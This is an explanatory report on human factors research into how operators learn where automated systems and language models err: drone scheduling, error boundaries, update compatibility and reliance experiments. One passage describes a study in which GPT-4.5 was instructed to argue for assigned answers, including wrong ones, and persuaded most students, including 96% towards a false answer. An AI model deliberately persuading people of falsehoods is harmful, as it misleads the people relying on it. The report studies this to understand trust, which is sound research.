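# How operators understand the limits of automated systems when goals and tasks change

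## What an operator needs to know about an automated system's limits

An automated system does work that a person would otherwise do, such as holding an aircraft on course or planning routes for a fleet. Most such systems still have an operator, the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the system and is responsible for the result. Operators need to know which decisions the system makes, which it is allowed to make, and where it stops being reliable. They also have to update that knowledge as orders change and tasks pass between person and machine. Human factors research, the study of how people work with technology, has long examined how operators do this and how they fail.

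One person controlling several unmanned vehicles is a compact example of the problem, and armed forces are now trying to make this routine. In January 2026, the US Department of War launched an industry challenge for software that lets a single operator task, manage and understand a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays a department statement.

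*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a test bed called OPS-USERS, in which one person supervises four vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Their mission is to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. An automated planner draws up the schedule, and the vehicles divide the tasks through a kind of auction. Each vehicle's computer bids on the tasks it could take, based on how much each would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. Planning takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks.

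When the planner finds a schedule with a predicted score 10% above the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green. The button opens three diagrams: the current schedule, the proposed one, and a working copy that the operator can change by dragging tasks into it. The diagrams show how much area each schedule would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it would cover. No new plan goes to the vehicles until the operator approves it. What must the operator know to decide within a few seconds whether to accept the proposed schedule?

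### Four things to know

In addition to the diagrams, the operator needs to know four easily confused things about the planner. Its *design limits* are the conditions and purposes for which its makers built and tested it. Its *error boundary* separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong, whatever its makers intended. Its *authority boundary* separates the actions it may take by itself from those that need a person's decision. Its *objective* is the goal its plans are meant to achieve, expressed as an objective function, the formula it uses to score possible plans.

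An operator can be right about any three of these and still be wrong about the fourth. The following cases are invented, but each is based on a documented property of OPS-USERS.

The planner represents uncertainty about the targets as probabilities over a map, but it does not handle uncertainty about the vehicles' own state, health or capabilities. If ice slows a drone below its specified speed, an operator who overlooks this design limit will accept a schedule that the drone cannot keep. An operator might well assume that the planner accounts for the condition of the vehicles, because it manages their fuel and automatically sends each one home to refuel.

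The planner can search poorly even though it was designed to search. The computation grows exponentially with path length, so in the experiment the vehicles planned their searches only four waypoints ahead. They chose good paths nearby but could neglect a remote corner where targets were likely. An operator who knows the design limits, the authority boundary and the objective, but believes the search is optimal, will not direct a search there.

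Cummings and colleagues measured how much this belief hurts performance. Thirty-one participants each did three ten-minute sessions, and nine of them worked with the planner as instructed, changing about 30% of its plans. The researchers compared these nine with one person who acted as a perfectly obedient operator in 27 trials. The nine found up to 50% more targets. They also covered up to 30% more area when prompts to replan came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when the prompts came every 120 seconds. The researchers detected no human contribution to tracking, where the automation kept hold of targets 79% to 99% of the time, and the number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ. People could help decide where to look but had little to add to the calculations.

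The 50% gain is a poor estimate for the average operator. After the sessions, the researchers used statistical clustering to identify the nine, and kept only their data because they had outperformed the other 22. The obedient operator also never created a search task, so the gain cannot be due to changed plans alone.

How well an automated system performs a task does not determine what it is allowed to do. The planner positioned the armed drone as well without human help as with it, yet only the operator is allowed to confirm that a target is hostile and approve a launch. The vehicles are, however, allowed to swap tasks among themselves after the operator has approved a plan, because they can repair the plan faster that way and can still do so when the radio link drops. An operator who believes that approval fixes which vehicle goes where might see a drone turn away from its target while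 another takes over, and suspect a fault. The operator might also miss the swap and tell headquarters that a drone is over one place when it has gone elsewhere.

That leaves the objective. In 2012 Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, put the original formula into words: the planner maximized the number of assigned tasks, weighted by priority, and minimized switching times. Fuel economy earns nothing under that formula. If headquarters asks for it, a plan that scores 10% higher may serve the order worse, and the button turns green all the same. (Clare and colleagues went on to test planners with adjustable weights under changing orders.)

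This kind of mismatch can arise even when orders do not change. Clare and colleagues describe a study by Forest and others in which six participants scheduled drones under instructions to favour high target value and short mission time. The plans that scored best on those two measures came from the version in which participants could not change the formula. The participants later confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and weighed other factors. The sample is very small, but the result shows that whether a plan is "better" depends on whose criteria are used to judge it.

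An operator could learn three of the four from a manual, because designers and commanders choose the design limits, the authority boundary and the objective function. The manual may not cover the error boundary, because nobody chooses it and often nobody has mapped it.

*Decision boundary* here means the line between the decisions a system can and may make and those it cannot or may not. In machine learning, the term refers more narrowly to the surface, in the space of possible inputs, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. For example, suppose a classifier computes a probability p(x) that the boat in image x is hostile, and labels the boat hostile when p(x) is at least 0.5. Its decision boundary in the machine-learning sense is the set of images for which p(x) = 0.5. A fishing boat with odd rigging might score 0.97, far from that boundary, and still be wrongly labeled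 hostile. The boundary also doesn't determine whether the system is allowed to act on the label.

### What the operator believes and does

An operator's *mental model* is their set of working beliefs about what the system does, why, and what it will do next. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, define the term as working knowledge of a system's dynamics, structure and causal relationships. "Knowledge" is slightly too strong, since a mental model can be false and still guide what a person does.

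*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and Seppelt use the word only for depending on automation to perform a function, and say *compliance* when automation changes how the operator responds to a situation. The definition above covers both. Trust is an attitude that influences reliance. *Over-reliance* is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and *under-reliance* is relying on it less than it warrants.

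The standard example of over-reliance is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. According to Lee and Seppelt, the ship lost its satellite positioning signal and the navigation system fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away. They continued to trust the chart despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give an example of the opposite error, in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

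The ship example also involves *modes*, which are states of a system that determine how it behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. Satellite positioning and dead reckoning looked the same on the chart, and the crew's mental model still matched a mode that had ended. This error is known as mode confusion.

*Task allocation* is the division of tasks and decisions between person and machine. In OPS-USERS, the planner handles refuelling on its own, the operator alone identifies targets, and the two share the search. The designers fixed this division in advance, but other systems change it during work.

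Operators in the OPS-USERS experiment relied on the planner both too much and too little. The obedient operator relied on it for everything and found fewer targets. Most of the 22 participants outside the collaborating group probably relied on it too little, since they ignored its prompts or followed them only some of the time, and they performed worse than the nine in that group. Their reasons may have had little to do with how they judged the planner's limits. Clare et al. report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants in an earlier experiment with such prompts.

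### From Bainbridge to misuse and disuse

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of a job makes the hard parts harder, because the operator loses the practice that the easy parts gave.

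She describes how operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has had no such time, and acts with minimal information and faded skills when something has probably gone wrong.

Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task." A plant installs a computer because it can do the job better than the operator. If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, the computer applies them faster than a person could and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, the operator has no clear basis for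 judging whether the computer's decision is acceptable.

The paper draws on process plants, flight decks and other people's studies, and reports no new experiment. The OPS-USERS results partly fit its argument. Nobody can redo in their head a schedule that a computer has optimized in under a second, and the operators added no measurable benefit where the work was calculation. But the nine collaborators improved the search without checking the planner's arithmetic, by sending vehicles to places that its short horizon had left out. Monitoring therefore seems more feasible for an operator who knows what the calculation omits.

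The remedies can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's notion of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to human factors engineering and its dependence on training, procedures, design and more automation.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three problems with how people use automation. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which they link to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. The concept of abuse is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, and it shifts some of the blame from operators to designers and managers.

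Designers often overlook how false alarms depend on the base rate, meaning how common the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of checks on a healthy machine. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, then 1,000 checks produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who has learned from experience that about ten in eleven alarms are false is correct. Ignoring the alarm may still be disuse if the consequences of missing a fault are serious enough, but it is hard to call it irrational.

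### Teammate or tool

Researchers also disagree about what the operator's mental model should represent. Some think capable machines are becoming teammates. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a hypothetical pilot who uses an autopilot as readily as an elevator but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. Although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify. With the drone, the pilot has to wonder whether it will help when needed and whether it understands the threat the same way.

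Lyons and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems from ordinary automation partly by their authority. A designer or operator decides beforehand the contexts and conditions in which ordinary automation operates, whereas an autonomous system has some power to direct its own actions. When people cannot see what determines a partner's behaviour, they need beliefs about its abilities and goals to cooperate with it. Human teams have well-studied ways of building such beliefs.

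The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines "teammates". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on research needs for military AI, describes his concern that the word creates expectations designers may be unable to meet and may mislead users. He prefers names such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control.

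The committee accepts that the objection has merit and that current AI systems fall well short of being effective teammates, but it keeps the team metaphor. Researchers define a team as members who depend on each other in a task that none could do alone. People and AI systems can work this way, and they need to coordinate more as machines become more capable. Team members need not all be human, since soldiers have long worked with animals. The committee adds that being on a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility.

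On that last point the two sides are close, since both want the human in charge. They disagree about how the word affects an operator's expectations, which is a question for experiments. The committee's argument doesn't answer it, because it is based on what team members have to do and know. Either word could mislead the operator of OPS-USERS. "Teammate" suggests a shared goal, but the planner has only its formula. "Tool" suggests something that does nothing until a person uses it, but these vehicles trade tasks on their own. A sense of companionship with a machine is also weak evidence of what it may decide. Lyons and colleagues themselves mention a robotic baby seal that draws a social response with no autonomy at all, and warehouse carts that may be highly autonomous but have no social relationship with anyone.

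In this report, *human-machine team* is only a functional term for one or more people and one or more automated systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. The committee does not expect such a team to automatically outperform its members. It judges that people must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. A user of Shneiderman's supertools would need the same abilities.

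## How operators learn where a system makes mistakes

Operators mostly learn where a system makes mistakes by watching it succeed and fail, because a manual can't describe error boundaries that nobody has mapped. How well they learn depends on the pattern of the errors, whether they find out the right answer afterwards, and whether the system stays the same while they are learning.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define the error boundary for a simple kind of human-machine team. The system receives an input x, such as a patient's record, and recommends an answer h(x), such as enrolling the patient in a special outpatient programme. The person accepts or overrides the recommendation, then receives a reward that depends on whether the decision was right. The error boundary is a function f that returns "true" when the recommendation is correct and "false" when it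 is wrong:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The operator's mental model is also a function. It returns "true" for the inputs on which the operator trusts the system:

m : x′ → {T, F}

Here x′ contains only the features that the operator can see. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication even though the electronic record doesn't show it, while the system may have newer test results than the doctor. The operator has to approximate f using different information from the system's, with limited memory and a limited number of cases.

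The operator accepts a wrong answer when m is true and f is false, and overrides a correct one when m is false and f is true.

### When to accept an answer

An operator who is unsure needs a probability rather than a yes or no. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is correct. Accepting a correct answer gains g, accepting a wrong one loses l, and doing the task oneself is worth v. Accepting is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, so an operator who wants the best average result should accept when

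pg − (1 − p)l > v.

Adding l to both sides gives p(g + l) > v + l, and therefore

p > (v + l)/(g + l).

The right-hand side contains only gains and losses, so if new orders increase the loss from a mistake, the threshold rises even though the system is no worse than before.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 boats as hostile or harmless and gets 80 right. A correct label earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. The operator can instead send a patrol, which always identifies the boat correctly but deducts the 1 point that a right answer earns, so v = 0. The threshold is (0 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.8. An operator who accepts every label gains 80 points and loses 80, for a total of 0.

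Now suppose all 20 errors fall among 25 boats photographed at dusk. Only 5 of those 25 labels are correct, so p is 0.2 at dusk and 1 in daylight. An operator who accepts only the daylight labels scores 75 with the same classifier.

Operators may have only partial knowledge of where a system makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues call an operator's mental model *over-fitted* when it misses some of the cases in which the system errs, and *over-generalised* when it includes cases the system handles correctly.

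| What the operator distrusts | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 of the dusk images, containing 12 errors (over-fitted) | 77 | 8 | 45 |
| All 25 dusk images | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| All dusk images and 10 daylight ones (over-generalised) | 65 | 0 | 65 |

An operator loses 30 points by trusting ten more dusk labels than they should, but only 10 by distrusting ten more daylight labels than they should. With penalties this large, an operator who is still learning does better to err towards distrust.

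The example gives v the same value for every boat, which is often unrealistic. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, discuss an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to follow the model, but did not make them significantly more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the people. If the operator also has trouble classifying boats at dusk, and there is no patrol to send, knowing that the classifier makes mistakes at dusk helps very little.

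### Learning by trial and error

Bansal and colleagues built a game called CAJA to study how people learn an error boundary. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes come down an assembly line, and the player decides whether each is defective. An AI adviser named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16, the same 1-to-4 ratio as in the boat example.

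The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to spot a defective object themselves. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. After each choice, the game showed the player the result and the money won or lost.

The researchers hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This may also have removed players who tried but failed to learn the boundary, so the results probably overstate how well the average person learns it.

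The remaining workers did learn, and the gap between their earnings and those of a player who knew the boundary shrank over the rounds. Learning could be uneven, though. One worker, who faced the small-circle rule, learned to override Marvin on small red circles after an expensive mistake but kept accepting wrong answers about small blue ones. The worker eventually learned to override those too, then made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then began to treat all small circles alike. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

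Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features grew, because players had more possible explanations for each error.

However, when the number of visible features was held constant, teams did better if the single combination of features that caused Marvin's errors had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. For example, "small red squares" takes longer to state than "red squares", but it covers fewer objects.

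Players also found it easier to learn where Marvin made mistakes when those mistakes were consistent. In the simplest version, Marvin was always wrong on objects that fit the rule and always right on the rest. In other versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule and always right on the rest. Players still improved with time, but had more trouble forming a correct mental model. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to 50%.

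The acceptance rule may be part of the reason. On the objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% threshold. Accepting on these objects earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right. Players had to find a faint pattern and gained little if they did, so the experiment can't fully separate the difficulty of learning an inconsistent boundary from the low reward for learning it.

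Real systems can be inconsistent for several reasons. Their designers may accept some stray errors in exchange for a simpler model. The outcome may be partly random. The errors may also follow a strict rule based on features the operator can't see. For example, if a classifier fails whenever a sensor overheats, but the screen doesn't show the sensor's temperature, the classifier's errors look random to the operator.

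The game gives players unusually good conditions for learning, with immediate feedback and few features, but they lack the expertise that would let a real operator recognise a bad answer directly. There is little other evidence on the question. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors paper, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the boundary

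What operators learn about one version of a system may not be true of the next. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients because they still trust the software's predictions for them.

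The researchers measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = (inputs that both versions get right) / (inputs that the old version gets right)

Suppose an update to the boat classifier raises its correct labels from 80 to 85 but keeps only 70 of the original 80. Its compatibility is 70/80 = 0.875. The update has corrected 15 of the 20 old errors and introduced 10 new ones. If all ten new errors involve daylight images, an operator who still accepts only daylight labels gets 65 right and 10 wrong, and scores 65 − 40 = 25, down from 75 before the update. Accepting every label would now also score 85 − 60 = 25, so what the operator knew about dusk no longer improves the score.

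The score counts every answer that changes from right to wrong, whether or not anyone relied on it. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for one operator. An update is *locally compatible* with an operator's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the operator trusted it. A *globally compatible* update introduces no new errors, so it is locally compatible with every operator's mental model. Developers with thousands of customers can't track what each one believes about the system, so the global standard is the practical one for them, even if they can only approach it.

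The researchers tested updates in the CAJA game. Workers labelled 150 objects with Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. At the 75th object, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, Marvin's errors kept the same pattern. For another, the update was compatible, so if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, the updated Marvin was equally accurate but made a new kind of error. The researchers compared all three groups with workers who received no update.

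Compatible updates improved the team's performance. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than those who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where Marvin made mistakes. Their performance later stabilised, so at least part of the harm was temporary, but it could continue if the developer releases another incompatible update before operators have adjusted.

Ordinary training methods do little to prevent this. The researchers trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The additional data improved performance in all six combinations of task and method, but average compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, a model of hospital deaths, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Updates smaller than this 25-fold increase in data may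 preserve more compatibility.

A developer can reduce the problem by changing what training penalises. Classifiers normally learn by minimising a loss L, which measures how wrong their predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λD

The dissonance D equals the ordinary loss on examples that the old version got right, and zero on the others. Training therefore penalises a new error more than an old error that the update fails to fix, and λ sets how much more. In the tests on the three tasks, compatibility could rise at first with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more. Developers can also explain to users what has changed, but a retrained classifier may differ from the old one in too many ways for anyone to summarise.

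### Whether generative models have a boundary that people can learn

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a written request. Its users face a harder version of the Marvin problem because they can ask about anything, which leaves no short list of features to watch, and because similar requests may get answers of very different quality. In one example from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), the model Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players as they swapped positions in a soccer puzzle, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

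Users can learn a pattern in a system's errors only if one exists. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used two measures to look for groups of questions worth warning people about. A group's *coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in it. Its *error ratio* is its number of wrong answers divided by its number of correct ones. The dusk images in the boat example have a coverage of 20/20 = 1 and an error ratio of 20/5 = 4.

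The researchers judged a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. Under the acceptance rule with v = 0, that cut-off suits a user who loses twice as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a correct one. With the 4-to-1 ratio of loss to gain used above, the cut-off would be 0.25, and more groups might qualify.

One of their tests used 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each requires. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the cut-off, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer, stronger GPT-4o had only one, containing 11.2%. A user of GPT-4o would have less to remember, but about nine in ten of its errors would still come in groups where it was usually right. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns, and both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that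 improving a model can remove its most recognisable errors and leave scattered ones that are harder to anticipate.

Someone also has to find such groups before users can be taught about them, and the automated methods that Stringham and colleagues tested had mixed success. Most users have to work out the pattern for themselves from the answers they happen to see.

### How people generalise from the errors they see

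Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people use an LLM's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A statistical model trained on their responses predicted that they would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

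The researchers used this model to estimate where people would rely on eight LLMs, and compared these estimates with the LLMs' actual answers. They varied the confidence a user would require before relying on an answer, setting the threshold at α/(1 + α), which is the acceptance rule with g = 1, l = α and v = 0. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99%, it came last with 0.379, behind much smaller and weaker models.

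Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious, but the effect is modest in their figures. At 99%, the best of the eight models scored 0.392, only 0.013 above GPT-4, and at 90% GPT-4 was still ahead. The estimates also apply to people who have seen only one answer, while regular users see many.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing an AI tool make errors affected people's reliance on it. The study examined the "jagged frontier", the tendency of AI systems to fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

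Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to the bidder, so the bids measure reliance in money.

People who had seen more errors bid only slightly less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had taken the tool's observed success rate as their own chance of winning and aimed for the best average result, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants seem to have been too cautious about the good tool and to have distinguished too little between good and bad ones. However, they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill.

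Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more. Questionnaires before and after the task did show a small effect of this kind on how useful participants expected AI to be, but in the bids, only those who rarely read or watched anything about AI showed signs of it. An average over all the new diagrams can't show whether people learned the error boundary, though, because someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, with no change in the average.

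### Why feedback matters

All of Marvin's players found out immediately whether he had been right. This feedback also helps people judge LLMs, at least when they only have to learn an overall success rate. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated how well they and a partner, either another person or an LLM, had done. Workers who never saw the real scores rated the LLM 3.0 points above themselves and the other person only 0.8 points above. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates within about four to six sets, but they still rated the more accurate LLMs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

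In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their behaviour as well as their estimates. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five two-choice reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, which was correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's initial choice.

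The model persuaded more students when it had been right more often. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The last figure is remarkable because the questions had only two choices, so students could have found the right answer by picking the one a consistently wrong model rejected. The students had also noticed the errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the model said incorrect things, they rated the consistently wrong model 5.6 and the consistently right one 3.0.

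The acceptance rule makes some of this behaviour seem more reasonable. The researchers chose the fifth question from those the student felt least sure about, so v was low. A student who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser who is right half the time. That doesn't justify following one who has been wrong all four times, although four cases is a small sample.

A good record could also mislead people. When the previously reliable model argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96% of the students. They had learned how often it was right but could not predict from its record where it would be wrong.

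Without feedback, participants could not learn even how often a model was wrong overall. In further experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were never told the right answers, and consistently wrong models were as persuasive as consistently right ones. In the paper's summary figures, the wrong models persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right ones 38%, compared with 21% and 67% when participants received feedback. These models were trying to persuade, which an ordinary assistant may not do, so the exact percentages may not carry over to everyday use.

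Outside the laboratory, the quality of an LLM's writing is a poor substitute for feedback on whether its answers are correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate an LLM's answers. Users who do notice errors seem to learn from them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, found that users who encountered plausible but false answers adjusted their trust to the context, including how much was at stake, rather than distrusting LLMs in general.

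That finding can only describe errors that people caught. A user who never discovers that an answer was false may count it as a success and become more confident in the area where the model fails. To avoid this, operators would have to check some answers that look right, not just suspicious ones, against an independent source.

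## How being told the limits changes reliance

Operators who learn where a system fails by trial and error have to accept some wrong answers first. Manufacturers and employers therefore try to teach them the limits in advance, through manuals, training and warnings. Whether this helps depends on whether the instruction improves the operator's mental model of the system, whether a better model changes what the operator relies on the system for, and whether that change improves the results.

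An operator who is told a system's limits may remember them without relying on the system differently, or may rely on it differently without making better decisions. For example, a navy might tell an operator that its boat classifier is unreliable at dusk. By the next evening patrol, the operator may have forgotten the warning. They may remember it but still accept a dusk label because the picture looks clear to them. Or they may reject every dusk label and identify boats no more accurately on their own.

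### A document, a practice round or neither

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) looked at all three questions in one experiment. They recruited 60 people at a university, nearly all experienced video game players, to fly simulated reconnaissance missions with an automated partner called the "agent". The player flew one aircraft over a two-dimensional map, and the agent, a rule-based program, flew another. In each four-minute round, they had to classify targets as hostile or neutral and identify the weapons of the hostile ones.

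An aircraft could classify a target safely from outside weapon range. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range and risk losing some of its ten health points. The researchers made the agent's aircraft tougher than the player's, so the team had a reason to divide the work unequally.

The player could control the agent in three modes. In Auto mode, the agent set its own priorities using two formulas. One calculated a risk level from the agent's health and the number of hostile targets nearby, which determined whether the agent looked for weapons as well as targets. The other sent the agent to the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, if it had at least seven more than any other quarter. In Priorities mode, the player made both choices and the agent planned its own path. In Override mode, the player told the agent to fly to a particular point or hold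 its position.

The researchers divided the players into three groups of 20. The documentation group read a six-page description of the agent's path planning, decision rules, strengths, weaknesses and technical details. Its format came from model cards, the summaries that developers publish with machine-learning models. The practice group flew a training round with the agent, with nothing at stake. The control group learned only that the agent would help them search and how to give it commands. The documentation and control groups did their training round without the agent.

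All the players then flew the same four maps and took a three-question quiz about what the agent would do.

| | Documentation | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it choose a near target or a distant cluster? | 60% correct | 47% | 45% |
| Would it detour to targets on its way to another quarter? | 80% correct | 89% | 75% |
| Would it favour a quarter with six more targets? | 45% correct | 47% | 30% |
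| Average quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Average points per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of points | 140 | 253 | 236 |

The quiz gives only weak evidence that instruction improved the players' mental models. If instruction had no effect, differences this large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. The interviews suggest that the two kinds of instruction led players to understand the agent differently. Players who had read the document more often explained the agent's behaviour by its internal processes, while those who had practised with the agent mostly described what it did.

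Instruction had a clearer effect on reliance. Compared with the control group, both instructed groups more often told the agent to identify weapons and less often told it to look only for targets. Giving the dangerous job to the tougher aircraft was a sensible strategy, and the control group also moved towards it in the later rounds. Instruction therefore mainly helped players start sooner on a strategy they could discover for themselves.

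Reliance changed even though quiz scores barely did. All three quiz questions were about where the agent would fly, and none asked which aircraft could take more damage. An operator who knows which one can take more damage can divide the work well without being able to predict the agent's route. In the interviews, 13 players, nine of whom had read the document, said that knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses was valuable. Twenty-three players, mostly from the other two groups, valued knowing how the agent made its decisions.

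Average scores were almost the same in all three groups. With 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

### Why readers of the document played safe

The scoring explains why a good strategy did not raise the average. A team earned 10 points for each target, 5 for each weapon, 70 for each health point the player had left and 15 for each second left on the clock. A player who found every target and avoided all damage earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for health. Many readers of the document settled for this, looking for targets themselves and leaving the weapons to the agent.

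However, the agent couldn't identify all the weapons in time by itself, and a team could only finish early by identifying everything, so the player had to take some of the risk to earn the time bonus. Suppose a player loses five health points, worth 350 points in the score, while helping with the weapons. Finishing 40 seconds early earns 600 points and leaves the player 250 ahead, but finishing 20 seconds early earns only 300 and leaves them 50 behind. In the experiment, many players who took this risk lost more than they gained. The best players earned both bonuses, and the fastest finish, with 84 seconds left, was worth 1,260 points.

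Bowers and colleagues conclude that readers of the document became fixated on the safe strategy. The document had given them a sound plan before the first round, so they had less reason to look for a better one. They were also cautious about the agent's modes, using Auto less and Override more than the other groups. Six players from the documentation and control groups said they hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and were unwilling to experiment when points were at stake. The practice group had already played a round in which they could experiment without risking points. Eight of its members said Auto was effective, compared with two across the other groups.

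Whether this caution was a mistake depends on the mission. The documentation group's scores varied less, with fewer very bad rounds and fewer very good ones, although the difference in spread could be due to chance. The group also had the highest average in the final round. A crew that could lose a real aircraft might prefer the documentation group's results to those of the practice group, which had nearly the same average but a much wider spread.

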